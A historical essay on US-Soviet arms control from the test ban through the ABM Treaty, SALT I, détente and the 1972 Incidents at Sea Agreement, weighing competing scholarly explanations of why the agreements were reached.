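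This account is open to doubt. Simon and Simon studied two crises, both of which ended well, and they accept that an observer can't tell real trust from acting as if one trusts. Two frightened leaders pursuing their own interests would also behave in much the same way. Simon and Simon's reading of Kosygin's first message has changed, too. In 2017 they argued that it lacked urgency and was probably written before the war began, to play for time. In 2020 they presented it as the start of a more trusting exchange.

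The successes of June 1967 have a simpler explanation. Soviet ships could see the American fleet, and Soviet observers might well have noticed aircraft flying towards the *Liberty*, but neither could tell what Johnson intended. He explained his intentions over the hotline, and Soviet leaders could compare his explanation with facts they had gathered themselves. His promise to restrain Israel was much less useful because he did not control Israel. If the hotline had worked mainly as a symbol of goodwill, we would expect these messages to have had more similar results.

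### Three inspections or seven

The test ban was a bigger concession for both governments than the hotline, because it limited what their weapons designers could do. Verification was the main obstacle to a comprehensive ban. Seismographs recorded underground explosions, but analysts could not always distinguish a small one from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case, and the Soviet government suspected that they would use such visits to spy.

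On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. He believed an American negotiator had told a Soviet diplomat that this would be enough. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he was encouraged, but that the negotiator had mentioned only a figure between eight and ten. Washington later came down to seven. Khrushchev stayed at three and felt cheated. That spring he told Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor carrying messages between the two leaders, that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and now looked foolish.

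Neither number had a firm scientific basis. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes each figure as a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept. In April 1963 the Western governments made a new proposal of about 30 inspections over several years, or slightly more than four a year, according to a press report of the time, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw even his offer of three.

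Settling the difference of four inspections would not have been enough to end nuclear testing. The two sides also had not agreed on how inspections would work, including how large an area the inspectors could search. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed a comprehensive ban, and the Senate might well have rejected one.

Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. Each side could detect tests above ground or under water from outside the rival's territory, for example by flying aircraft that collected radioactive dust. Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham reached agreement with Gromyko in Moscow in ten days. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but settled for a promise to discuss it. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It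 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

The West had offered almost the same partial ban in August 1962, and Moscow had refused it. The missile crisis is the obvious reason Moscow changed its position, but the treaty also served interests that had little to do with the fear of a Soviet-American war. Both countries had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have a year earlier. Radioactive fallout, which scientists were finding in milk and in children's teeth, alarmed the public, and the National Security Archive (2003) credits the treaty with easing that anxiety. The Soviet Union was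 also falling out with China, which was working on its own bomb. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would join him in restraining the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the idea.

### The price of the Senate's consent

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs could have sunk the treaty by testifying that it endangered the country, and several senators were waiting to hear from them. Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, urged the Senate to reject it. The Chiefs supported the treaty, but only on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

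- an extensive and continuing programme of underground tests;
- well-funded weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists;
- readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Kennedy accepted all four safeguards and repeated his assurances in a letter to the Senate's party leaders in September. This helped win over Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator with a strong interest in defence, who had made the safeguards a condition of his support. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it came into force on 10 October.

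Kennedy had in effect won the consent of the treaty's domestic opponents by promising more of the nuclear testing it was supposed to restrain. The safeguard on detection made the treaty safer to keep, and readiness to resume testing gave Moscow a reason not to cheat. But the promise of extensive underground testing also gave the laboratories and the armed services a stake in preventing any wider ban. The treaty received 14 more Senate votes than it needed, which may suggest that Kennedy conceded more than he had to. However, he could not have known the margin in August, and it could have been much smaller without the Chiefs' support.

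Both countries kept testing underground. The United States carried out about 700 more tests before it stopped in 1992, and the Soviet Union nearly 500 before it stopped in 1990. Each tested more than twice as many times after the treaty as before it, and both kept developing new warheads, including those that let one missile strike several targets. France and China refused to sign. China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964 and kept testing there until 1980. France had moved its tests underground but returned to the atmosphere in 1966. The treaty's preamble called for an end to all nuclear tests for all time, but Washington and Moscow did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996.

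## 1964 to 1972: the ABM Treaty and the choice to stay vulnerable

While the underground tests continued, engineers in both countries were working on a defence against nuclear missiles. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. In the 1960s, these interceptors also carried nuclear warheads. By 1966 the Soviet Union was building such a system around Moscow, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted one that would cover the whole country thinly and 25 cities more heavily. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty in which each promised not to defend its territory against the other's missiles.

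### Why a thin defence threatens retaliation

Suppose two rivals have 1,000 single-warhead missiles each, and one of them builds 100 interceptors. Each interceptor can engage one warhead and stops it 70 percent of the time, so the system stops 70 warheads on average. If the rival attacks first with all 1,000 missiles, 930 warheads get through and the defended country is ruined. Now suppose the defended country attacks first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles on the ground. The rival retaliates with the remaining 100, the interceptors stop 70, and 30 get through.

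The same system therefore weakens an attack by 7 percent and retaliation by 70 percent, so it protects a country much better if that country strikes first. Even if its owner built it purely out of fear, the rival's planners cannot see that motive and have to plan for the worse case. They also have a new reason to fire early in a crisis, because if they wait, they could lose 900 missiles to a first strike and have the shield stop most of the rest. The shield makes a first strike look less suicidal, though still not sensible, because thirty nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for the attacker.

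The rival's cost of cancelling the shield depends on whether its new missiles would survive a first strike. The 100 interceptors stop 70 warheads, so the rival now needs 170 surviving missiles to land 100 warheads in retaliation, as it could before. If a first strike would still destroy nine in ten of its missiles, it needs 1,700 in total, 700 more than it has. If it puts the new missiles on submarines that the enemy cannot find, it needs only 70 more. It could instead put three warheads on each missile it already has. The 100 missiles that survive would then carry 300 warheads, and 230 would get through.

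*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, added estimates to this argument. It compared a light defence, with extra protection for 25 cities, and a heavy one, with extra protection for 50. McNamara's staff estimated how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976, with and without new Soviet missiles built in response to the defence.

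| American defence | Estimated cost | American dead, no Soviet response | American dead, after a Soviet response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | 100 million |
| Light | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavy | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The Soviet response in the last column was 200 mobile missiles against the light defence or 650 against the heavy one. McNamara thought it "virtually certain", in substance, that Moscow would respond, because he believed its leaders, like Washington's, wanted a force that could retaliate after any attack. He concluded that the defence would not reduce the damage "in any meaningful sense", though by his own figures the heavy system would still have saved 25 million people.

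His estimates also showed that missiles were cheaper than defences only at lower levels of retaliation. If Soviet leaders thought that being able to kill 22 million Americans in retaliation would deter an attack, they could offset four dollars of American defence with one dollar of missiles. If they thought they needed to kill 44 million, the costs were equal. At 66 million, they would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. The argument against defence therefore depended less on the relative cost of missiles than on Moscow's determination to pay for them.

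All these figures depended on the interceptors working well, which was doubtful. An attacker could add decoys, or blind the radars by exploding the first warheads high in the atmosphere. In 1959 the army had asked to build an earlier system, Nike-Zeus. McNamara thought most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was ready.

Washington was already reacting to Soviet defences the way McNamara expected Moscow to react to American ones. Intelligence analysts could not agree whether a second Soviet system, which they called Tallinn, was meant to stop missiles or only bombers. McNamara planned on the assumption that the major Soviet cities would have some missile defence by the early 1970s, and his response included a new Minuteman missile with three separately aimed warheads.

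### How the argument reached Moscow

Scientists from both blocs had begun discussing the problem some years earlier. At the Pugwash Conferences, which began in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957, they met as individuals and did not speak for their governments. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues, who thought defence was obviously good, were unconvinced. A smaller Soviet-American group, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, continued to meet. According to the National Security Archive (2021), Doty said in 1967 that mutual deterrence was an "unpleasant code by which to live" but had worked.

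Some of the same people advised presidents. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists James Killian, George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, all former presidential science advisers, among the people Johnson consulted about missile defence. McNamara later said publicly that every presidential science adviser had opposed a system to protect the population from a Soviet attack.

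Kosygin made the case for missile defences in London in February 1967, when British ministers asked him to help halt ABM systems. The National Security Archive's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes on the British record. Kosygin called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He argued that a country that built defences and no new offensive weapons was more peaceful than one that did the opposite, and that if the superpowers stopped building defences, they would spend the money on offence. He proved largely right about the money over the next few years. But he also told the British that he fully understood how one side's defences stimulated the other side's offence, that ABM systems were very costly, and that his government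 had not made a final decision.

Johnson took up the subject with Kosygin that June at Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarises what the two sides said about missiles. On the morning of 23 June Kosygin told Johnson that offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than defences did. Over lunch, at Johnson's request, McNamara urged limits on both. Kosygin replied that he would agree if McNamara would consider the whole arms race, and McNamara repeated that he meant both offensive and defensive weapons. That afternoon Kosygin said he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones. Two days later Johnson asked more than once when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives, but Kosygin first wanted to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East, where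 the June war had ended about two weeks earlier.

The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the Soviet leaders as baffled at Glassboro and says it was doubtless the first time the party leadership had heard about the relationship between offence and defence in any detail. That is hard to believe of Kosygin, who had accurately stated the American argument in the London conversation four months earlier. Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador in Washington, gave a more plausible explanation in a talk that August, which was reported in a letter to Secretary of State Dean Rusk (National Security Archive, 1967). He indicated that the Soviet government had debated the question at length, and that diplomats struggled to answer opponents who raised technical objections. He also thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people, because McNamara had been much more convincing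 when the two of them talked alone.

By 1970 Soviet negotiators were pressing for a treaty to limit missile defences. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits this to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who shared a theory of how nuclear wars might start and how to prevent them. No one had experience of a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations depended heavily on abstract models, which gave the people who built them unusual influence. Adler argues that these experts first persuaded their own government and that their ideas then spread to the Soviet Union.

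The order of events fits this explanation well. Soviet scientists heard the argument in 1964, Kosygin could repeat it in 1967 while rejecting its conclusion, and his government accepted limits in 1970. But in 1967 the only ABM system under construction was Soviet. By 1970 the United States was building one too, with better radars and computers, and even a Soviet leader who had learned nothing from Pugwash would have wanted to stop it. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its defences around Moscow, which suggests that its leaders were more worried about American interceptors than about interceptors in general.

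### The fight over Safeguard

In San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara explained the case against missile defence and then announced that the United States would build a missile defence system. *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara* (1967) uses the term assured destruction for a second-strike capability large enough to end the attacker's society. McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He argued that a heavy American defence would push Moscow to build more missiles until it had cancelled the advantage. According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), the system he announced was directed against China, which had few missiles and could not respond in the same way.

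Besides the concern about China, Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him if he gave up defences without getting anything from Moscow. In August, Rostow (1967) had also noted in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the system would give American Minuteman missiles significant protection against a Soviet attack. Defending missile silos was easier to reconcile with McNamara's theory, since it protected the ability to retaliate. But Soviet planners had to consider that the same radars could later support a defence of cities.

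The government called the system Sentinel and planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near several large cities, where residents protested. Hubert Humphrey, who had just lost the 1968 presidential election to Richard Nixon, publicly opposed it. In the Minnesota Historical Society's *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System and Urges Arms Negotiations*, he predicted that it would force another round of arms building. Washington and Moscow had been about to announce negotiations in August 1968 when Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson's presidency ended before the talks could begin.

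Nixon wanted an ABM system, and in March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed one called Safeguard, with a dozen sites. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, by the historian John Maurer, describes the argument inside the administration. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than anything the Soviets could build. The secretary of state, William Rogers, and Gerard Smith, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to ban ABM systems because they would upset the nuclear balance. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on Safeguard's first phase, and the vice president, Spiro Agnew, broke the tie in its favour.

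Because of the vote, Laird and Packard doubted by that autumn that Congress would ever pay for all twelve sites, so they now tried to limit the Soviet Union to about two, the number the United States was likely to have. Rogers and Smith also wanted a low limit, but for the opposite reason. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet negotiators accepted the principle at once.

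Laird and Packard soon regretted it. Senators hinted that they might fund more sites if the sites protected only missile silos, and in 1971 the Pentagon began demanding four American sites for one Soviet site. After most of a year, the American delegation had come down to two for one. The Pentagon then suggested that the United States spread thousands of small interceptors among its silos while the Soviets kept only their site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal terms.

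The other obstacle was offensive missiles, which Moscow wanted to leave for later. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would sign a treaty on defences together with "certain measures" on offence. Nixon and Kissinger settled the last details at the Moscow summit a year later, while much of the US delegation waited in Helsinki. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk (2012), calls the talks a train wreck that still produced the two enemies' first agreements to regulate their strategic competition.

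### The terms of the treaty

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, signed the treaty on 26 May 1972. In Article I, each country promised not to build a missile defence of its national territory or provide a base for one ("The World and Japan" Database, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, 1972). The second promise mattered because large radars take years to build, while a factory can turn out interceptors fairly quickly. A country that already had radars everywhere could therefore have broken the treaty at short notice.

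Article III allowed each side two exceptions, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each site could have up to 100 interceptors within a radius of 150 kilometres, along with a limited number of radars. Even if all 200 interceptors had worked perfectly, they would have made little difference to a retaliation of a thousand or more warheads. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air or in space, and of mobile systems on land. It also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, since either would have made the limit on launchers meaningless. Article VI met the American worry about Tallinn by barring both sides from upgrading other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, to shoot down strategic missiles.

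Under Article XII, each side checked the other with national technical means, meaning its own satellites and sensors, and neither let foreign inspectors in. Both governments promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately conceal things from them. This was a considerable change for the Soviet Union, which had treated aerial photography as spying in 1955 and shot down a U-2 in 1960. Inspection from space was possible because the things to count were large and fixed in place.

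Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. Officials from both countries could use it to raise suspicious activities, supply information voluntarily and discuss amendments. It had no judge and could not impose a penalty. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice, on much the same grounds as the test ban treaty, if it stated which extraordinary events had led it to withdraw. Pentagon and White House officials insisted on this clause because they hoped to build a nationwide missile defence one day, though Soviet negotiators and the American supporters of a permanent ban saw no need for it.

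Under the treaty, neither government had to trust the other very far. A government that cheated would have needed years to build a useful national defence, and its rival could have watched the work by satellite and added missiles in the meantime. A government that kept the treaty while the other cheated would therefore have lost little before it found out, whereas under the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy it could have lost everything.

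In 1974 the two countries agreed to limit themselves to one site each. The Soviet Union kept Moscow, and the United States chose its missile field in North Dakota. The army declared the North Dakota site fully operational in September 1975, and Congress closed it within months. According to the National Security Archive, this was the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own.

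### The missiles it left alone

The companion agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine-launched, if older launchers are scrapped | 710 | 950 |

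The Soviet Union got higher ceilings, which angered some American senators. But the agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States was well ahead, or the number of warheads on a missile. American engineers had already developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 of them by the time the freeze expired in 1977.

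MIRVs were the most important weapon to limit if the aim was to make a first strike unattractive. One missile with three accurate warheads could in principle destroy three silos, and if each silo held a similar missile, the attacker would use three warheads to destroy nine. McNamara had justified MIRVs as a way to get through Soviet defences. The treaty had just removed most of that justification, but the United States kept building them.

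In 1970, each side offered limits on MIRVs that were hard for the other to accept. The American proposal would have banned testing and deployment but required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed testing, so Soviet engineers could have caught up, and satellites could not have counted the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that negotiators deliberately left warheads out of the agreement because the American lead in warheads balanced the Soviet lead in missiles. The Wilson Center is more critical, arguing that Nixon and Kissinger gambled on MIRVs to restore American superiority and underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would build its own. Once the Soviet Union had MIRVs,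 its lead in missiles mattered much more.

Thomas Schelling, whose theory had done much to inspire these talks, was satisfied with the 1972 agreements. By 1985, according to Cameron, he was complaining that arms control had gone wrong. In his view, negotiators had argued about numbers of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and the ratio of warheads to targets, which mattered more to whether a first strike could succeed.

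### Krasnoyarsk and the American withdrawal

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Article VI of the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and point outward. Radars there can warn of an attack, but they are exposed to it and poorly placed to direct interceptors over the interior. The Soviet government claimed the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. American officials raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission for years without result, while Soviet officials complained about American radar upgrades in Greenland and Britain.

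In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, let members of Congress visit the site, which was far from finished. Two years later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to tear it down. The most likely motive for the violation was money, since building on the frozen ground further north would have cost much more. A single radar could not have supported a national defence, so satellites had found the violation long before it was dangerous, as the treaty required, but the Soviet government took six years and a change of leader to admit it.

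The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by a decade. In the 1990s American officials became more concerned about small missile forces in countries such as North Korea, and missile defence technology had improved. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the treaty to allow a limited national defence, and Russia refused. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Workers broke ground for a missile defence site in Alaska a few days later, and the United States deployed the first system in 2004. Trachtenberg (2024), a former Pentagon official who objects to leaving the country defenceless for the sake of "stability", calls that system rudimentary.

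Russia did not respond by rapidly building more missiles. Its president, Vladimir Putin, called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* points out that the two countries still signed a treaty in 2002 to cut their forces to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each. Russia's restraint is weak evidence against McNamara's prediction, because he was describing a heavy defence against the Soviet Union, and a few interceptors meant for North Korea could not have stopped a Russian retaliation. In 2018 Putin did present several new nuclear weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal, although by then he had other reasons to want them.

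### Shared danger, competition or Congress?

The ABM Treaty appears to write the idea of shared danger into law. Its preamble describes nuclear war as devastating for all mankind, and both countries gave up a weapon that might have protected them. But archival evidence complicates this reading. *Competitive arms control* (Maurer, 2022) argues that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States had the advantage.

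Maurer's best evidence is what officials wrote and proposed in private. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Laird and Packard pushed for unequal limits long after the Soviets had accepted equal ones. They also fought to keep a test site and the right to do research, though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer attributes the result to the two American factions' different time horizons. Rogers and Smith got immediate limits on a dangerous technology, while Laird and Packard got time to improve it. On this view, the 2001 withdrawal from the treaty completed the Pentagon's plan.

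Cameron puts more weight on Congress. Nixon wanted new weapons to bargain with, but the Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending, and he saw from the Safeguard vote how hard it would be to match the Soviet buildup. He signed the treaty because it was the best deal he could get. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Cameron's book *The Double Game* draws on declassified conversations that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon had with their closest advisers as they struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with public demands.

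The political scientist Brendan Green goes further, using the period to attack the theory that mutual vulnerability makes nuclear competition pointless. According to PRIO's summary of his book *The Revolution that Failed*, weapons' ability to survive an attack varied over time and between the two countries, so officials had reason to think the balance could shift. They therefore combined arms control with new efforts to compete. Perkovich, in a piece also titled *The Revolution That Failed*, values Green's archival reporting but thinks he attacks a straw man, since the theory's main proponents never claimed that vulnerability would end all competition in world politics.

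Perkovich's objection is a good one, and it also bears on Maurer's argument. Rivals can compete for an edge while fearing the same war. McNamara's 1966 memorandum was secret, so he was not writing to please the public, and it rests on the belief that the Soviet Union had the same need for a secure deterrent as the United States. Smith and Rogers argued along similar lines inside Nixon's government. The Pentagon's plans for an American advantage failed because Moscow would not agree to them. Competition explains the gaps in the agreements, above all on MIRVs, better than it explains the equal limits on defences.

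The congressional explanation still has to account for why senators objected to Safeguard. They did so partly because of its cost and the Vietnam War, but also because scientists had told them that it would not work and would provoke the Soviets. Nixon may have yielded to people who held the shared-danger view without holding it himself.

Historians know much less about Soviet motives. Maurer acknowledges that they have few documents from the Soviet side, and most claims rest on what Soviet officials told foreigners or on what the government later built. That evidence is equally consistent with a real change of mind about missile defence and with a calculation that the Americans were about to win that part of the race.

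Nixon's own statements also leave the question open. A few weeks before the Moscow summit, he said privately that no president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn, and he believed only American strength kept the world from going communist. When he came home, he told Congress that the agreements had made both nations more secure and given people everywhere less to fear.

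## 1972 to 1980: détente and why it broke down

Three days after they signed the ABM Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, a twelve-point statement of how their countries meant to treat each other. Its subjects ranged from preventing nuclear war to encouraging tourism. It became the founding text of détente, a French word for the relaxing of tension that came to describe Soviet-American relations in the 1970s. Less than eight years later, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and President Jimmy Carter had asked the Senate to put off the next arms treaty, SALT II.

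### What each side wanted

Nixon and Kissinger did not expect Soviet leaders to give up their ambitions, but they hoped to make restraint more profitable. They used linkage, an approach the Palme Commission later rejected, which made progress in one negotiation depend on the rival's conduct elsewhere. In *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger (1982) describes it as offering trade and technology in return for Soviet restraint abroad. In September 1974 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a Soviet Union with a stake in many agreements would have more to lose by returning to confrontation. The other half of the policy was to resist Moscow, as Kissinger says Nixon had done, for example, in the India-Pakistan war of 1971 and in a dispute over Cienfuegos, a Cuban port where the Soviet navy seemed to be building a submarine base.

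Brezhnev wanted the United States to treat the Soviet Union as an equal. By the early 1970s the two countries had reached parity, meaning roughly equal strategic strength, and he expected the Americans to behave accordingly. Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow in April 1972 to prepare the summit. According to the American memorandum of their conversation, he admitted that Washington had once felt it must negotiate from superior strength. Brezhnev called that a complete waste of time, and Kissinger assured him that those days were over. When Brezhnev brought up Nixon's toast in China, which said that the Americans and the Chinese held the future of the world in their hands, Kissinger replied that Nixon had given it after drinking a lot of Chinese liquor at a long banquet.

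Brezhnev did not think equality required the Soviet Union to stop helping revolutions. In Soviet doctrine, "peaceful coexistence" ruled out war between capitalist and communist states, but the struggle between the two systems continued by other means. Brezhnev told the Communist Party congress in February 1976 that détente applied to relations between states and could not abolish the laws of class struggle. Soviet leaders saw no contradiction in reducing the danger of war with the United States while arming its opponents in Africa.

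Both governments therefore saw each other as adversaries who faced a shared danger, but they disagreed about which parts of their rivalry needed restraint. Nixon and Kissinger thought that rivalry in the Third World could lead to a nuclear confrontation, so they wanted restraint there too. Brezhnev thought the superpowers could keep that rivalry separate from their own relations.

### Three phrases in the Basic Principles

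*Basic Principles of Relations* (1972; text in "The World and Japan" Database) begins by stating that there is no alternative to "peaceful coexistence" in the nuclear age. Americans could take the phrase to mean living in peace. Soviet officials had used it for years in a narrower sense, so when Nixon signed, he appeared to them to accept their account of how the two systems would compete.

The second principle condemned efforts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other, directly or indirectly". Washington took this to mean that Moscow should not exploit local wars. Moscow saw revolutions in Africa as the result of history, not Soviet scheming, so it did not consider helping them a pursuit of unilateral advantage. Soviet leaders were more inclined to see unilateral advantage in American attempts to regain nuclear superiority or to shut them out of Middle Eastern diplomacy.

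The same principle based each side's security interests on "equality". The Americans took this to describe the nuclear balance. Brezhnev's government thought it also gave the Soviet Union the same right as the United States to a say in every region of the world.

The two sides also disagreed about the document's status. In February 1973 Georgy Arbatov, Moscow's best-known academic specialist on the United States, treated it as a statement of international legal principles (*Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History). Kissinger told the senators in 1974 that it was only an aspiration and a yardstick for judging Soviet behaviour, not a legal contract.

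According to American Foreign Relations' *The high point of superpower diplomacy*, the Soviet government drafted the declaration and the Americans accepted it without significant changes, which obscured the central conflicts of the rivalry. This criticism is fair, though neither leader would probably have signed a more exact text. The vague wording later gave each of them grounds to accuse the other of bad faith.

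### The 1973 agreement and the nuclear alert

Brezhnev had also been asking for a pledge that the superpowers would never use nuclear weapons against each other. NATO could not accept this, because it relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks invaded Western Europe. Kissinger spent a year rewriting the proposal, and a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, did much of the drafting.

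The result was the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Washington on 22 June 1973. Article I made it "an objective of their policies" to remove the danger of nuclear war. In Article II, each side agreed not to threaten or use force against the other, the other's allies or any other country in circumstances that might endanger peace. Article IV required "urgent consultations" whenever a nuclear conflict seemed possible, including one that began between other countries. Article VI left existing alliances untouched.

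Kissinger read Article II as making the promise to avoid nuclear war depend on a promise to avoid any use of force, so the United States would be free to respond as it chose if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe or China. Soviet leaders put more weight on Article IV, which they read as an American commitment to manage the world's most dangerous crises jointly with Moscow. Several NATO governments and China feared that the Soviet reading was correct.

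Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, less than four months later. Soviet leaders had known for several days that war was coming and had flown Soviet families out of both countries, but they did not warn Washington. Americans later called this a breach of the new agreements. Brezhnev could answer that he had insisted to Nixon, at a late-night meeting in California in June, that the Middle East would explode without a settlement, and that Nixon had not taken him seriously. After the war began, each superpower flew weapons to the side it supported.

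The two governments did consult. Kissinger went to Moscow on 20 October and agreed with Brezhnev on ceasefire terms, which the UN Security Council adopted on the 22nd. Israeli forces then continued to advance and cut off an Egyptian army near Suez. On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together. He added that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if Nixon refused. American intelligence had already noticed that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert.

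Kissinger met the defence secretary, the head of the CIA and a few other officials in the White House that night. Nixon, who was in the worst days of the Watergate scandal so far, was upstairs and by most accounts asleep. Shortly before midnight the group raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including the nuclear forces, to Defense Condition 3, above the normal peacetime level. They replied to Brezhnev in Nixon's name that the Soviet Union would violate both the Basic Principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement if it sent troops on its own. Egypt dropped its request for superpower troops the next day, and the Security Council sent a force without them.

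Kissinger counts the alert among the successful cases of resistance to Soviet pressure. But Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings during the war, recalled that the leadership had no intention of sending troops, could not understand why Washington had reacted so strongly, and decided not to respond. If he is right, the alert prevented nothing. Kissinger's group could not have known this, with Soviet airborne divisions on alert and a threatening letter in front of them. Each side had taken a precaution that looked like preparation for an attack, despite having agreed to consult each other.

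Over the next two years Kissinger brokered deals between Israel and its neighbours and kept the Soviet Union almost entirely out of the talks. Egypt, which had been Moscow's most important Arab ally, moved to the American side, giving the United States a clear unilateral advantage.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

The Incidents at Sea Agreement attracted much less attention in 1972. In the 1960s Soviet and American crews had bumped each other's ships, flown low over them and practised attacks on them. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes a Soviet bomber that made several close passes over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* in May 1968, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane. An American captain who saw a bomber flying straight at his ship had only moments to decide whether it was attacking.

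Washington had proposed talks that March, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the quick result, after only two nine-day sessions, to the naval staffs who did the negotiating and kept politics out of it. John Warner, the American navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before the ABM Treaty. Its main rules were these:

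- Ships must keep far enough apart to avoid a collision, including when one is spying on the other.
- Ships must not get in the way of the other side's formations or of carriers launching and recovering aircraft.
- Crews must not simulate attacks, shine searchlights on the other ship's bridge or launch objects towards it.
- Pilots must approach with caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
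- Each side must use agreed signals and, as a rule, give three to five days' notice of anything at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The Soviet negotiators had also wanted to fix minimum distances in metres. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that the American navy refused and that the Soviets gave way in return for a promise to discuss it again. Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2017.

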